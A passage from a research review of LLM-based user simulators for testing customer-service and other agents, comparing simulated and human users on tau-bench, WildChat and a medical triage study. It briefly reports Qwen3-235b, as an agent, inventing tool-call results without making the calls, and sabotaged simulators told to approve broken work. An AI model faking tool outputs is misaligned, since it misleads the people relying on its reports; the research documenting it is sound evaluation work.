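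Choosing a bigger model doesn't reliably bring a simulator closer to real users. Llama-3.1-8B was closer than Llama-3.3-70B on both tasks, and the smaller Qwen models showed no consistent trend with size. Training a model as an assistant may make it less like real users. On writing, the base version of Qwen3.5-4B was closer to them, scoring .557 compared with .609 for the version with further training. This fits the finding by Naous and colleagues that base models make better starting points for simulators, but it comes from one pair of models on one task.

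Many of the simulators also resemble each other. Of the pairs the researchers compared, 30% had a divergence below .10, much less than any simulator's divergence from real users. A shop that gets the same test result from three similar simulators has therefore learned little more than it would have from one.

### Where the gap comes from

The overall score combines six facets on which simulators do very unevenly. These are the divergences on coding when the researchers cluster each facet separately:

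| Facet | Other real users | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | UserLM-8b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests | .039 | .126 | .163 | .229 |
| Background given | .029 | .202 | .222 | .242 |
| Reactions to answers | .032 | .279 | .302 | .408 |
| Tone and style | .028 | .550 | .417 | .356 |
| DAMSL labels | .026 | .425 | .429 | .431 |
| SGD labels | .321 | .676 | .627 | .505 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best overall score on coding. Of these three simulators, it is the closest to real users in how it makes requests and gives background, but the furthest from them in tone and style. The best choice of simulator therefore depends on which behaviour matters in the test. For an agent that has to ask for missing order numbers, how users give background is likely to matter more than their tone.

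The bottom row is not very reliable. Two groups of real users already differ by .321 on the SGD labels, more than ten times the floor for most other facets, so the method measures this facet poorly.

To find out which behaviours cause the gap, Mehri and colleagues sorted the clusters into three categories. They called a cluster well captured if it contained roughly equal numbers of real and simulated users, missed if real users dominated, and hallucinated (which this report calls invented) if simulated users did. They then searched the descriptions for words that were typical of one category and uncommon in the other two. They published this analysis for Gemini 3.1 Pro on coding.

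The simulator reproduced the problem-solving part of the conversation well. Typical terms in the well-captured clusters include "requesting alternative", "rejects proposed" and "proactively corrects". Simulated users, like real ones, tested code, reported errors and turned down solutions that didn't work.

The missed clusters contain terms such as "message terse", "authoritative" and "command fix". Users in these clusters give short orders and treat the assistant as a tool. The analysis drops common words, possibly including "not", so other terms in the list, such as "did respond" and "evaluation occurred", may come from descriptions of users who took what they needed and left without responding or evaluating the answer.

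The invented clusters are full of enthusiasm, such as "thanks awesome", "consistent positivity" and "formal pleasantries". They also include "direct termination" and "immediately termination", which the test may have produced. The simulator is instructed to end the conversation with a stop marker, whereas real users just stop writing. If the marker was still in the transcripts given to the describing model, part of the measured gap doesn't reflect how well the simulator imitates people. A team can rule this out by deleting the marker before the description step.

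These lists are more useful for improving a simulator than the overall score. A developer can't do much with a divergence of .246, but can act on learning that the simulator thanks the assistant too often and rarely gives curt orders.

### Narrowing the gap

If one simulator misses behaviour that another shows, using both should help. Mehri and colleagues tried this by choosing one of two simulators at random for each conversation.

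| Pair | Coding: better one alone | Coding: mixed | Writing: better one alone | Writing: mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 | .246 | .226 | .466 | .459 |
| gpt-oss-120b and UserLM-8b | .343 | .309 | .411 | .438 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and UserLM-8b | .246 | .251 | .411 | .401 |
| gemma-4-31B and Claude Haiku 4.5 | .297 | .346 | .545 | .572 |

If the clusters stay the same, an even mixture of two simulators can't have a higher divergence than the average of their separate divergences. A mixture is therefore more interesting when its divergence is lower than that of the better simulator. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 achieves this on both tasks, but the gains are small, and a divergence of .226 is still eight times the floor. Adding Claude Haiku 4.5 to gemma-4-31B made the result worse, because the two behave alike and Claude Haiku 4.5 is further from real users.

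Telling a single simulator how to vary its behaviour has produced much larger gains. Triaridis and colleagues had a language model compare small batches of real coding conversations and list the attributes on which users differed. They recorded which of these attributes appeared in each of 600 conversations. They then drew new combinations at roughly the frequencies in the data and gave the simulator one combination for each conversation. They tested the results on the same 5,000 coding conversations, which included none of the 600.

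| Simulator | Prompt only | With a ready-made persona | With attributes from real users |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | .587 | .616 | .532 |
| GPT-5.5 | .517 | .537 | .309 |
| GPT-4o | .636 | .653 | .366 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | .607 | .617 | .328 |
| Kimi K2.6 | .609 | .606 | .298 |

The personas, selected to suit coding tasks from a large collection of character descriptions called PersonaHub, made four of the five simulators slightly worse. A persona describes who someone is, so the model has to infer how that person would type, while the attributes describe the behaviour directly. The attribute method may have a small built-in advantage because both the attributes and the scoring rely on language models to put users' behaviour into words, but that is unlikely to account for a drop from .609 to .298.

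Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity*, reached a similar result by giving the simulator a description of one particular user's behaviour along with the task. Across 700 conversations from seven collections, this lowered the divergence from .389 to .315 when an untrained model wrote the descriptions, and from .354 to .273 after they trained that model to write them. Sorting only 700 conversations into 500 clusters produces a divergence of nearly .2 by chance, so the simulators may have been closer to the original users than these figures indicate. In a separate test, even a description of an unrelated user's behaviour made the simulation more faithful than no description, so some of the benefit comes from steering the model away from its habits as an assistant.

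### What else affects the score

The most serious problem with the comparison is that real and simulated users talked to different assistants, and people react to what an assistant does. The real WildChat users talked to OpenAI's older models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to Qwen3.5-122B. If the older models made more mistakes, real users had more to complain about, and even a perfect simulator would complain less when talking to Qwen. The floor doesn't correct for this, because both groups of real users talked to the older assistants. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge the problem. Measuring its effect would require real people to talk to Qwen.

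A real user comes with half-finished code, earlier attempts and a deadline, but the simulator gets only a goal summary, which is a short statement of what the user wanted. Some of its generic behaviour may be a reasonable response to having so little information.

The results of Triaridis and colleagues suggest how much such choices can change the score. GPT-5.5 scored .517 in their study with a plain prompt, about twice the .248 that GPT-5.4 scored in the original study on the same real conversations. The newer model is unlikely to be that much worse at playing a user, and the studies differed in other ways. Triaridis and colleagues used a different assistant, GPT-5.4, and wrote new goals because the published data didn't include the original ones. The new goals were about 40 words long and deliberately left out code and fine details. Scores from different studies are therefore not comparable,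 so a shop can't adopt .25 as a pass mark and can only rank simulators that it has tested under the same conditions.

Mehri and colleagues analysed only English conversations about coding and writing. All the real conversations came from WildChat, whose users probably include an unusual number of developers. Real customers who want a refund may differ from simulated ones in other ways. To find out, a shop would have to apply the method to its own transcripts and perhaps add a facet for behaviour that matters in its business, such as whether customers have their order number ready.

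A simulator can also score well when its individual conversations don't make sense. If it swapped the behaviour of the patient and impatient users, the shares would stay the same. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) points out that similarity across a population can hide simulated users who pursue the wrong goal or ignore a constraint. The score also can't separate wanted differences, such as the lying customer, from unwanted ones.

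Mehri and colleagues did not measure how the gap affects the training or evaluation of assistants, so their results don't show whether a simulator with lower divergence gives a better estimate of an agent's success rate.

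## Finding differences that make test results wrong

Researchers repeat a test with people in place of the simulator to find out whether a difference in behaviour changes how often the assistant succeeds. If the success rate changes, the transcripts can help show which of the users' habits are responsible.

### The same tasks with people and with simulators

Zhou and colleagues recruited their 451 participants in the United States through Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in studies. Three people attempted each of the 165 τ-bench tasks, which produced 495 conversations, and each participant filled in a survey afterward. The researchers then had 31 language models play the same customers with the same agent, GPT-5.2.

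The agent completed 63.6% of the tasks with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose models that simulated users, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. A shop that relied on that simulator would expect the agent to fail in about 22 of every 100 conversations, but it failed in about 36 of every 100 with people.

The index on which Zhou and colleagues rated the simulators, called the User-Sim Index, is the average of six scores out of 100:

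| Part of the index | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Communication style | Length, politeness, repetition and variety of messages |
| Information pattern | How much detail users give and how early |
| Clarification | Expressions of doubt or certainty, and questions |
| Reaction to errors | Emotion, accusations and changes of plan |
| Outcome calibration | The agent's success rate at each level of task difficulty |
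| Evaluation | A model's ratings of a conversation and those of the person who had it |

For each behaviour in the first four parts, the researchers compare the simulator's rate M with the people's rate H using the formula 100 × 2 × min(M, H) / (M + H), so equal rates score 100. GPT-4o scores 7 on short messages, which it almost never writes (1.0% against 29.0% for people), and 48 on politeness, which it shows more often than people do.

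Outcome calibration uses a measure called **expected calibration error**. The researchers sort the tasks into five levels of difficulty. For each level, they take the gap between the success rate with simulated users and the success rate with people. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to levels with more tasks.

A simulator can score high on the index and still forecast poorly. GPT-5.1 scored 73.5, close to the best simulator's 76.0, but its calibration error was 17.2 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored only 60.3, but its error was 8.1 points, no larger than the error between two groups of people. A shop that wants to predict its success rate would do better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, even though it sounds less like a customer. The index's measures can also miss serious faults. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues sabotaged a simulator in ten ways, such as telling it to approve broken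 work, and the measures they adapted from the index detected none of them.

### How cooperative users make the task easier

Simulated customers can help an agent by giving information early and by staying patient when it makes mistakes. Zhou and colleagues illustrate both with transcripts.

In one task the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human participant typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent got an authentication error and had to ask again. Later, the participant couldn't say which order the purifier belonged to. The conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, and the agent found the order at once. GPT-4o then confirmed the item, the order number and the refund method in one message, and finished in three turns.

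In an airline task, the agent opened the wrong booking. The human participant wrote "Wrong reservation" and then repeated it. GPT-4o, playing the customer, apologised, asked the agent to help find the right booking and suggested something else it could do in the meantime. The test's design also encourages this patience. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) points out that the τ-bench simulator produces its stop marker only when it has achieved its goal. An agent that makes a mistake therefore usually gets another chance, whereas a real customer might leave.

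How much each habit adds to the success rate is less clear. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the agent on 375 tasks from the τ-bench family and changed only the simulator. The average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across seven simulators. They then had a language model check whether each simulated user had followed its instructions, including one to wait for the agent to ask before giving information.

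Early disclosure was the most common violation, but it had no clear effect on success. When the user disclosed something early, the agent's success rate was 4 points lower on average but 3 points higher in the median comparison. In successful conversations with these users, however, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked slightly fewer questions. GPT-5.5 could apparently have obtained the information anyway.

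On these tasks, then, early disclosure barely distorts the forecast of a strong agent's success rate, though it might inflate the score of a weaker agent that fails to ask for missing details. Jain and Sandhu compared different conversations, so the tasks in which users disclosed early may have been harder or easier than the rest. A shop could test this for its own agent by running each task twice with the same simulator, once as usual and once with an instruction to give all the details in the first message.

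*ARGUS* (2026) is more pessimistic. Across two test collections, 48.1% to 60.6% of agents' successes with ordinary simulators came from conversations in which the simulated user had broken its instructions. Many of these users had disclosed information early or given in when the agent struggled. *ARGUS* calls such results "illusory successes", but this is an overstatement because the agent might have succeeded even if the user had followed its instructions. The results for GPT-5.5 suggest that it often would have. A customer who accepts the wrong refund because the agent can't find the right one is also a more serious problem than one who gives a phone number too soon.

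Cooperative simulated users can also hide faults that a success rate doesn't measure. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 146 people with simulated users who asked assistants for help planning trips, meals, gifts or a course of study. The simulated users gave only positive feedback in 99.6% of conversations, compared with 25.1% for people, and promised to follow the advice in 95.6%, compared with 13.6%. People wrote much shorter messages. They also asked for specifics, such as a weather forecast or a link to a course, and the assistants made things up more often in reply to them.

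That last result is less certain than the others. Real users marked invented answers in their own conversations, while outside annotators marked them in the simulated ones, and the real and simulated users talked to partly different assistants. The explanation is still plausible, because a user who thanks the assistant for a general travel plan without asking for train times never finds out that it would have invented them.

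Asking the simulated user to grade the conversation adds another source of error. In the τ-bench study, GPT-5.1 and people rated the same conversations, and GPT-5.1's score for how human the agent seemed was higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

### Low success can come from a broken simulator

If cooperative simulators make a test too easy, a simulator that lowers the success rate may look like an improvement even when it makes the test too hard. Zhou and colleagues tested four models that other groups had fine-tuned to imitate people, including UserLM-8b, and the agent did worse with all four than with people. Naous and colleagues had interpreted a similar drop as a sign of realism when they introduced UserLM-8b. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey of simulated environments, repeats that interpretation.

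Zhou and colleagues disagree, attributing the low success rates to the models' limited ability to follow complicated role-playing instructions. They cite the models' low scores on the User-Sim Index as support. These scores are weak evidence, because a simulator can also lose points for its style. But other researchers have since examined whether the simulated user or the assistant causes the failures.

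*CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reused 483 of the human conversations and ran the same tasks with several simulators. A language model attributed each failure to the agent, the user or the test environment, using categories the researchers had checked and refined. The agent succeeded 61% of the time with people and 22% with UserLM-8b. The share of failures caused by the user was 54 percentage points higher with UserLM-8b than with people. Much of the added difficulty therefore came from the simulated customer losing track of its task.

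*Reliable User Simulation in Complex Multi-Step Workflows* (2026) reports an even clearer case, in which 137 of 500 test conversations with an ordinary simulator failed. Yet in a sample of conversations, the assistant chose the right tool 99.98% of the time and filled in the right details 99.67% of the time. Half of the errors in the failed conversations were "goal drift", in which the simulator skipped a step, did things in the wrong order or switched to its fallback option too early. A more reliable way of steering the same simulator reduced the failures to 34, which lowered the assistant's apparent failure rate from 27% to 7% without any change to the assistant.

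Jain and Sandhu found the same pattern on a smaller scale. When a simulated user strayed from its goal, the agent's success rate fell by 52 points on average. The agent succeeded least often with the simulator GPT-5.4-mini, which also broke its instructions most often.

A low success rate alone does not show that a stress test is useful. A customer who withholds an order number until the agent asks for it is difficult, but a good agent can still help. If the simulated customer forgets which item it was supposed to return, no agent can reach the correct outcome. Testers who deliberately make simulated users uncooperative also have to rule out this fault.

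A shop can look for these differences by reading transcripts. In *τ-Knowledge* (2026), two people with customer service experience labeled every simulated message as having no error, an error harmless to the task, or a critical error. A critical error is one that could stop even a correct agent from succeeding, such as invented identity details or contradictory demands. They found critical errors in only 4 of 194 conversations, so not every simulator has a serious problem of this kind.

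The labels catch simulated users who make the task impossible, but not those who make it too easy. *AppWorld-UL* (2026) has a similar limitation. Its reviewers asked whether a person would have replied in much the same way as the simulated user, and judged only 4 of 312 replies to be wrong. Reviewers using this test would accept every patient reply to an agent's mistake, even if no simulated user ever lost patience. However, the benchmark's main score varied with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points when different models played the user, so the choice of simulator may matter less there than on τ-bench.

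### A prompt that made the simulator worse

Once a team knows how its simulated customers differ from people, it can describe the differences in the prompt and ask the model to correct them. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks. In the new prompt, they told the model to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, ask for clarification, push back and show frustration after errors.

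| Measure | People | Plain prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Messages with a change of plan | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 18 points | 29 points |
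| User-Sim Index | – | 70.9 | 64.6 |

The prompt partly corrected the simulated users' excess politeness and early disclosure. But it doubled their expressions of uncertainty, which had been about right, and they showed less emotion than before even though the prompt asked for frustration. The estimate of the success rate also became less accurate. Zhou and colleagues tried only one such prompt on one model, and they don't conclude that prompting can't work.

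Kantharuban and Mueller found a similar trade-off with ready-made methods for writing personas. When Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite played the customer without a persona, the agent's success rate differed by 21 points from its rate with real people. PPol personas made the simulated customer harder for a judge model to distinguish from a person, but increased the difference to 34 points. With their own method, which uses recorded conversations to learn instructions for the simulator, the difference was 12 points. With GPT-5.4 Mini, the same method did not improve on the plain prompt, for which the difference was already only 9 points.

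This is probably because a persona changes several things at once. Telling the simulator to sound impatient may shorten its messages, as intended, but also make it drop part of its task. After editing the prompt, a team should again compare success rates between simulated and real users, even if the new messages look more natural.

### Errors that cancel out in the average

A simulator can give nearly the right overall success rate and still be wrong about most tasks. Seshadri and colleagues showed this on the retail half of τ-bench, with GPT-4o as the agent. They first changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Sonnet 4.5. They could not tell whether the newer model was better at playing the customer or had been trained on the benchmark.

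They then chose 18 tasks for people to attempt. A simulated customer, also played by GPT-4o, had gone through each task five times, and the researchers picked three tasks at each level of success from 0 out of 5 to 5 out of 5. About 40 people in each of several groups took part, and each person did four tasks. The formula for the calibration error was

Σ wᵢ × |hᵢ − sᵢ|

where hᵢ is the agent's success rate with people at difficulty level i, sᵢ is its success rate with simulated users, and wᵢ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

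Across the 18 tasks, the agent's success rate averaged 50% with the simulated customer, by design, and 45.2% with American participants. These averages differ by only about 5 points because the simulated rates were too low on some tasks and too high on others, and the errors partly cancel. The calibration error was 15.1 points. On the hardest tasks, where the agent had never succeeded with the simulated customer, it succeeded with 30.8% of people. On tasks with a simulated success rate of 60%, it succeeded with 39.0%.

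Part of the gap on the hardest tasks probably comes from how the researchers selected them. An agent that completes a task 20% of the time will fail five times in a row about a third of the time. Some tasks in the 0% group would therefore have gone better if rerun with the same simulator.

The gap on moderate tasks is harder to explain this way. The agent succeeded 67.8% of the time across all retail tasks with this simulator, so tasks that happened to score 60% should have stayed about the same or improved slightly on a rerun. A fall to 39.0% suggests a real difference between simulated and human customers, though it depends on only three tasks. Zhou and colleagues reduced the selection problem by defining a task's difficulty as the agent's average success rate across all their simulators.

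A shop's mix of requests may differ from the benchmark's. If most of its customers bring moderately difficult problems, the errors will no longer cancel out, and the forecast could be 20 points too high.

### Users the simulator represents worst

Averages can also hide differences between groups of people. Seshadri and colleagues compared white Americans who said they mostly used Standard American English with Black Americans who said they mostly used African American Vernacular English.

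| Group | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

With this number of participants, chance alone would produce a calibration error of 4 or 5 points. The difference in success rates remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was largest among people aged 55 and over, where the rates were 52.1% and 33.4%, but only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English in that age group took part. Since race and dialect varied together in the study, it can't show how much of the difference is due to the way people wrote.

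The researchers compared both groups with the same simulated customers, whose success rate averaged 50%. The larger calibration error therefore largely reflects the agent's poorer service to speakers of African American Vernacular English. A shop that tested only with the simulator would have missed this. *Large Language Models’ Simulation of Patient Comprehension of Discharge Summaries* reports a similar problem in health care, where models reproduced the understanding of highly educated patients better than that of disadvantaged groups.

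Seshadri and colleagues also tried to make the simulator match real users better by changing its prompt. Telling it to be less polite reduced the calibration error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. Giving the simulated customer an Indian name and location reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but the equivalent change for Kenya increased it by 8.6.

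These shifts are hard to interpret because the researchers re-sorted the tasks into difficulty levels after each change. After the politeness prompt, 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different level, which they took as evidence that the prompt matters. But if an agent completes a task half the time, five new runs will put the task in a different level about three times out of four, even with the same prompt.

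### Different failures call for different repairs

A shop that tests its agent to improve it needs the tests to produce the same kinds of failures that happen with real customers, as well as the same number. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people, matched for difficulty, and judged who caused each failure. The agent alone caused 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people, while the user alone caused 40.0% and 62.2%, respectively.

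The agent also made different mistakes with simulated customers than with people. In 31.4% of all conversations with simulated customers, it left out information that the task required or got it wrong. With people, this happened in 12.2% to 23.6% of conversations, depending on the group. The agent more often took actions that the task didn't call for when it dealt with people.

A developer who saw only the simulated conversations would probably try to make the agent's answers more complete. That might help, but the human conversations instead suggest having the agent check that it has understood the customer before it acts. A better agent could prevent some failures that users cause. If a customer names the wrong order, for example, the agent can list the items in that order and ask whether it is the right one.

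### Simulated patients and medical advice

The most consequential mismatch so far comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written descriptions of a patient's symptoms and circumstances, drawn from a set of ten. Participants had to say what kind of care the patient needed, from self-care at home to an ambulance, and name the conditions that might be responsible. Some consulted one of three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted health website.

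The researchers later repeated the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of every patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients consulting a model | 60.7% | 57.3% |
| People consulting a model | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People who consulted a model were no better than the control group at choosing the level of care, and were worse at naming a relevant condition. Tests with simulated patients made the models look much better.

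The simulated patients' scores also failed to show which scenarios people would do badly in. Bean and colleagues fitted a line to predict people's scores in each scenario from the simulated scores. A slope of 1 would mean that a ten-point difference between two scenarios with simulated patients predicted a ten-point difference with people. The slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33 for choosing the level of care, and zero or slightly negative for naming conditions. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, either all ten simulated patients chose the right level of care or all ten chose the wrong one. People given the same scenario varied far more.

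In 16 of 30 sampled conversations, participants began with an incomplete account of the symptoms, and they added more later in only 7 of those. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many participants left it out of their final answer. Participants had to choose among several suggestions, most of them wrong, and did little better than chance.

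A simulated patient probably has less trouble at both stages. It has the whole scenario in its prompt, and it can pick out the most likely suggestion because GPT-4o has extensive medical knowledge. It was told that it had no medical knowledge, but an instruction can't remove what a model has learned. The user's final answer determines the score in this test, so the simulator's own ability affected the result.

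Newer assistants may explain themselves better than these three did. Finding out would take another experiment with people, because the tests with simulated patients did not reveal the problem.

### What paid role-players can stand in for

The people in these studies were acting out someone else's problem, which limits what their results can establish.

Participants are good evidence of how people communicate. They type in fragments, misread long answers, forget details and write in their own dialect, and an assistant has to cope with all of this from real users too. When the assistant fails because a participant gave only a name and postcode, it would probably also have failed with a real customer who did the same.

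Participants who role-play users are less reliable when the outcome depends on what the user knows or wants. A person with a severe headache can check whether their neck is stiff, but a participant playing that person knows only what the scenario mentions. On τ-bench, a participant who forgets one of the customer's conditions may end up with the wrong order, which the automatic score counts as a failure. Real customers can also forget things or change their minds, but they don't work from instructions. Some of the 62.2% of failures that Seshadri and colleagues blamed on human users may therefore come from the role-playing.

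Participants' opinions don't establish whether the agent succeeded. In the study by Zhou and colleagues, people considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations with failing automatic scores. They may have noticed acceptable solutions that the scoring rule didn't allow for, or they may have overlooked mistakes because they weren't going to receive the parcel.

Role-players also have different reasons from real customers to continue or give up. They are paid for finishing a study and lose nothing if the refund fails. Zhou and colleagues kept only conversations in which a judge model rated the participant's effort at playing the role as reasonable. This sensibly excluded people who clicked through the study for the payment, but it may also have excluded behaviour like that of careless or impatient customers. The 63.6% success rate could therefore be too high or too low for real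 customers. To learn how often customers give up, a shop needs records of what real customers did, such as the purchase outcomes that *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* uses.

Neither τ-bench study shows whether tests with simulated users rank agents in the wrong order, because people talked to only one agent in each study. To check this at moderate cost, Zhou and colleagues suggest that a team rank all its agents using simulated users, then have people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain to see whether the ranking holds.

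## Building difficult users who still give a fair test

A shop that wants to know how its agent copes with difficult customers usually has to create them on purpose. A failure with such a customer counts against the agent only if four conditions hold:

- **The task can be done.** The tools and the policy allow the outcome that the scoring rule treats as correct.
- **The customer conveys what the agent needs.** The details may come late or in fragments, but a good agent can get all of them.
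- **A person could behave this way.** The behaviour can be rare, as long as it isn't a quirk of a language model playing a part.
- **The scoring does not penalise the behaviour itself.** A talkative customer makes a conversation longer, so the agent shouldn't fail merely because the conversation was long.

*Non-Collaborative User Simulators for Tool Agents* (Shim, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes difficult simulated customers built with most of these conditions in mind, in enough detail to check how well the design meets them.

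### Four kinds of uncooperative customer

The researchers started from marketing studies of customers who are hard to serve and from records of people talking to chatbots. They left out physical abuse, fraud and toxic language, so they only partly cover customers who lie and threaten the shop's reputation. They sorted what remained into four kinds of behaviour.

| Behaviour | Where it comes from | What the simulator does |
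|---|---|---|
| Unavailable requests | Marketing studies of unreasonable requests and complaints | Adds three requests that the agent's tools can't fulfil, such as a window seat when the booking tool has no seat option |
| Digression | Marketing studies of customers who want rapport or constant attention | Adds remarks and questions unrelated to the task, and complains if the agent ignores them |
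| Impatience | Marketing studies of angry customers, and records of anger at chatbots | Insults, threatens or hurries the agent after a failure or delay, with a probability that rises each time |
| Incomplete messages | Real messages in WildChat and LMSYS, another collection of chatbot conversations | Shortens a message to something like "Book train, 2", or cuts it off partway, as in "I want to res" |

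Unavailable requests are created by changing the customer's instruction. For the other difficult behaviors, the simulator starts from an ordinary cooperative customer, and other language models then add to or rewrite the messages. This keeps what the customer has to say largely separate from how the customer says it.

### Making sure the customer says everything

Goal alignment is the condition that a simulated user conveys everything the assistant needs to complete the task. Shim and colleagues enforce it in five steps:

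1. They split each customer's instruction into pieces of information, such as the destination, the day and the number of passengers.
2. After each message, a tracker records which pieces the customer has given. If the simulator cuts a message short, the tracker marks the lost part as unsent so that the customer will give it again.
3. If the simulator tries to end the conversation with pieces outstanding, a language model adds them to the customer's message.
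4. Another model checks whether the customer is ending too early. Without this check, a customer might tell the agent to go ahead with a booking and stop in the same message, which leaves the agent no chance to make the booking.
5. After the conversation, GPT-4o-mini goes through the customer's messages again. If a piece is missing, the researchers discard the run and repeat it until it passes.

Few runs needed repeating. In a sample of 1,230 conversations, 37 (3.0%) failed the final check, and apparently none of those customers had withheld anything the agent needed. In 18 cases the checking model was wrong, for instance because it didn't count "Wi-Fi" as internet access. In 10, the customer had mostly skipped instructions that never became relevant, such as a second-choice flight when the first choice was available. In the other nine, the customer left out background information, such as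 a new interest in gaming. A graduate student's judgements of 40 conversations mostly matched the model's (a correlation of 0.77).

The check detects only omissions, so a customer who asks for two tickets and later for three would pass. The simulator also supplies any missing details before it leaves, so an agent that never asks for them will usually get them anyway. A shop that cares whether its agent asks should have the simulated customer reveal some details only when asked, and count a missing question as the agent's mistake.

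### What the behaviour cost the agents

The researchers tested five agents on 157 τ-bench tasks and on 89 booking tasks from MultiWOZ, a collection of dialogues about restaurants, hotels, trains and taxis. Each agent attempted each task four times with each kind of customer, and succeeded only if the final database exactly matched the correct one. These are the average drops from the success rate with cooperative customers:

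| Behaviour | Drop in percentage points | Drop relative to the cooperative rate |
|---|---|---|
| Digression | 10.7 | 29.1% |
| Incomplete messages | 6.7 | 17.7% |
| Unavailable requests | 4.9 | 12.3% |
| Impatience | 4.4 | 10.6% |

Weak agents have a lot of influence on the 29.1% figure that Shim and colleagues quote. When customers digressed, GPT-4.1-nano fell from 23.6% to 9.8% on MultiWOZ, a relative drop of more than half, while GPT-4.1-mini, the strongest of the five agents, fell only from 92.7% to 89.3%. Current models are stronger than all five and may cope better still.

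Some of the failures were plainly the agent's fault, however the customer behaved. On MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b sometimes made up the results of tool calls instead of making the calls. It did so 0.33 times per conversation with cooperative customers, 1.01 times with customers who digressed and 1.13 times with customers who made unavailable requests.

The researchers also combined behaviours in pairs, with GPT-4.1-mini as the agent. For comparison, they used a simpler simulator that had descriptions of the behaviours in its prompt but no tracker or rewriting. The success rates on MultiWOZ were:

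| Customer | Full simulator | Prompt-only simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 92.7% | 93.5% |
| Digression and incomplete messages | 76.1% | 87.6% |
| Incomplete messages and unavailable requests | 78.1% | 90.4% |
| Incomplete messages and impatience | 80.1% | 92.4% |
| Impatience and unavailable requests | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| Impatience and digression | 82.9% | 90.2% |
| Digression and unavailable requests | 86.0% | 84.6% |

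Shim and colleagues consider the most damaging pair, digression with incomplete messages, less natural because people who abbreviate when they type seldom ramble as well. But incomplete messages did almost as much damage when combined with unavailable requests, which is easy to imagine in a real chat, so the result doesn't depend on an odd pairing.

### How much of the drop comes from the step limit

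An agent failed automatically if it hadn't finished within 30 steps, counting both tool calls and replies to the customer. Digression uses up steps by design. When the agent ignores a customer's small talk, the simulator writes a complaint, which sometimes replaces the customer's next useful message. The agent then has to use a step on a message unrelated to the task. On MultiWOZ, agents were also told in their instructions that the conversation would end after 16 turns, which gave them a reason to ignore small talk and so provoke more complaints.

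Shim and colleagues reran the MultiWOZ tasks with a limit of 50 steps for the two agents that had scored lowest on them. The table shows the drop in success rate, in percentage points, compared with cooperative users.

| Agent and behaviour | 30 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30b, digression | 21.1 | 13.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano, digression | 13.8 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3-30b, incomplete messages | 22.2 | 13.5 |
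| GPT-4.1-nano, incomplete messages | 8.9 | 5.9 |

They conclude that the gap between cooperative and difficult customers stays comparable whatever the limit. The limit seems to matter more than that, since roughly a third of the drop disappears in each row. Each success rate comes from 356 conversations, so chance could account for several points, but all four changes go in the same direction.

Nobody reran the stronger agents, but the number of conversations that hit the step limit gives some idea of how much the limit contributed to their drops in success rate. With digressing customers on MultiWOZ, Qwen3-235b's success rate fell by 20.5 points, while the share of its conversations that failed at the limit rose only from 5% to 9%, so the limit can explain at most about a fifth of the drop. The same calculation across every agent on both benchmarks shows that the limit explains at most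 roughly 70% of the average drop. The true share is probably well below that, because many of the conversations that ran out of steps would have failed anyway.

So digression does harm agents, but 29.1% overstates the harm. A limit would be fair if it reflected how long customers are willing to wait, but a customer who is enjoying the chat is in no hurry. A shop can avoid the problem by raising the limit until the success rate stops changing and reporting separately how many conversations reached the limit.

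### Changes to the tasks themselves

The researchers removed the tool for transferring customers to a human, along with the eight of τ-bench's 165 tasks in which a transfer is the correct outcome. In an earlier trial with 240 conversations for each kind of customer, GPT-4.1-mini had transferred 17 cooperative customers but 87 impatient ones.

Leaving out the eight tasks made almost no difference. The five agents averaged 75.0% on them with cooperative customers and 73.8% with digressing ones, so including them would have reduced the average τ-bench drop from 7.0 points to about 6.7.

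Removing the transfer tool matters more, because a transfer counts as a failure in the other 157 tasks. With the tool available, impatience would probably have looked much more damaging. But a real shop may want its agent to hand an angry customer to a person. A shop whose agent can make transfers should keep the tool in the test and decide beforehand which transfers are acceptable.

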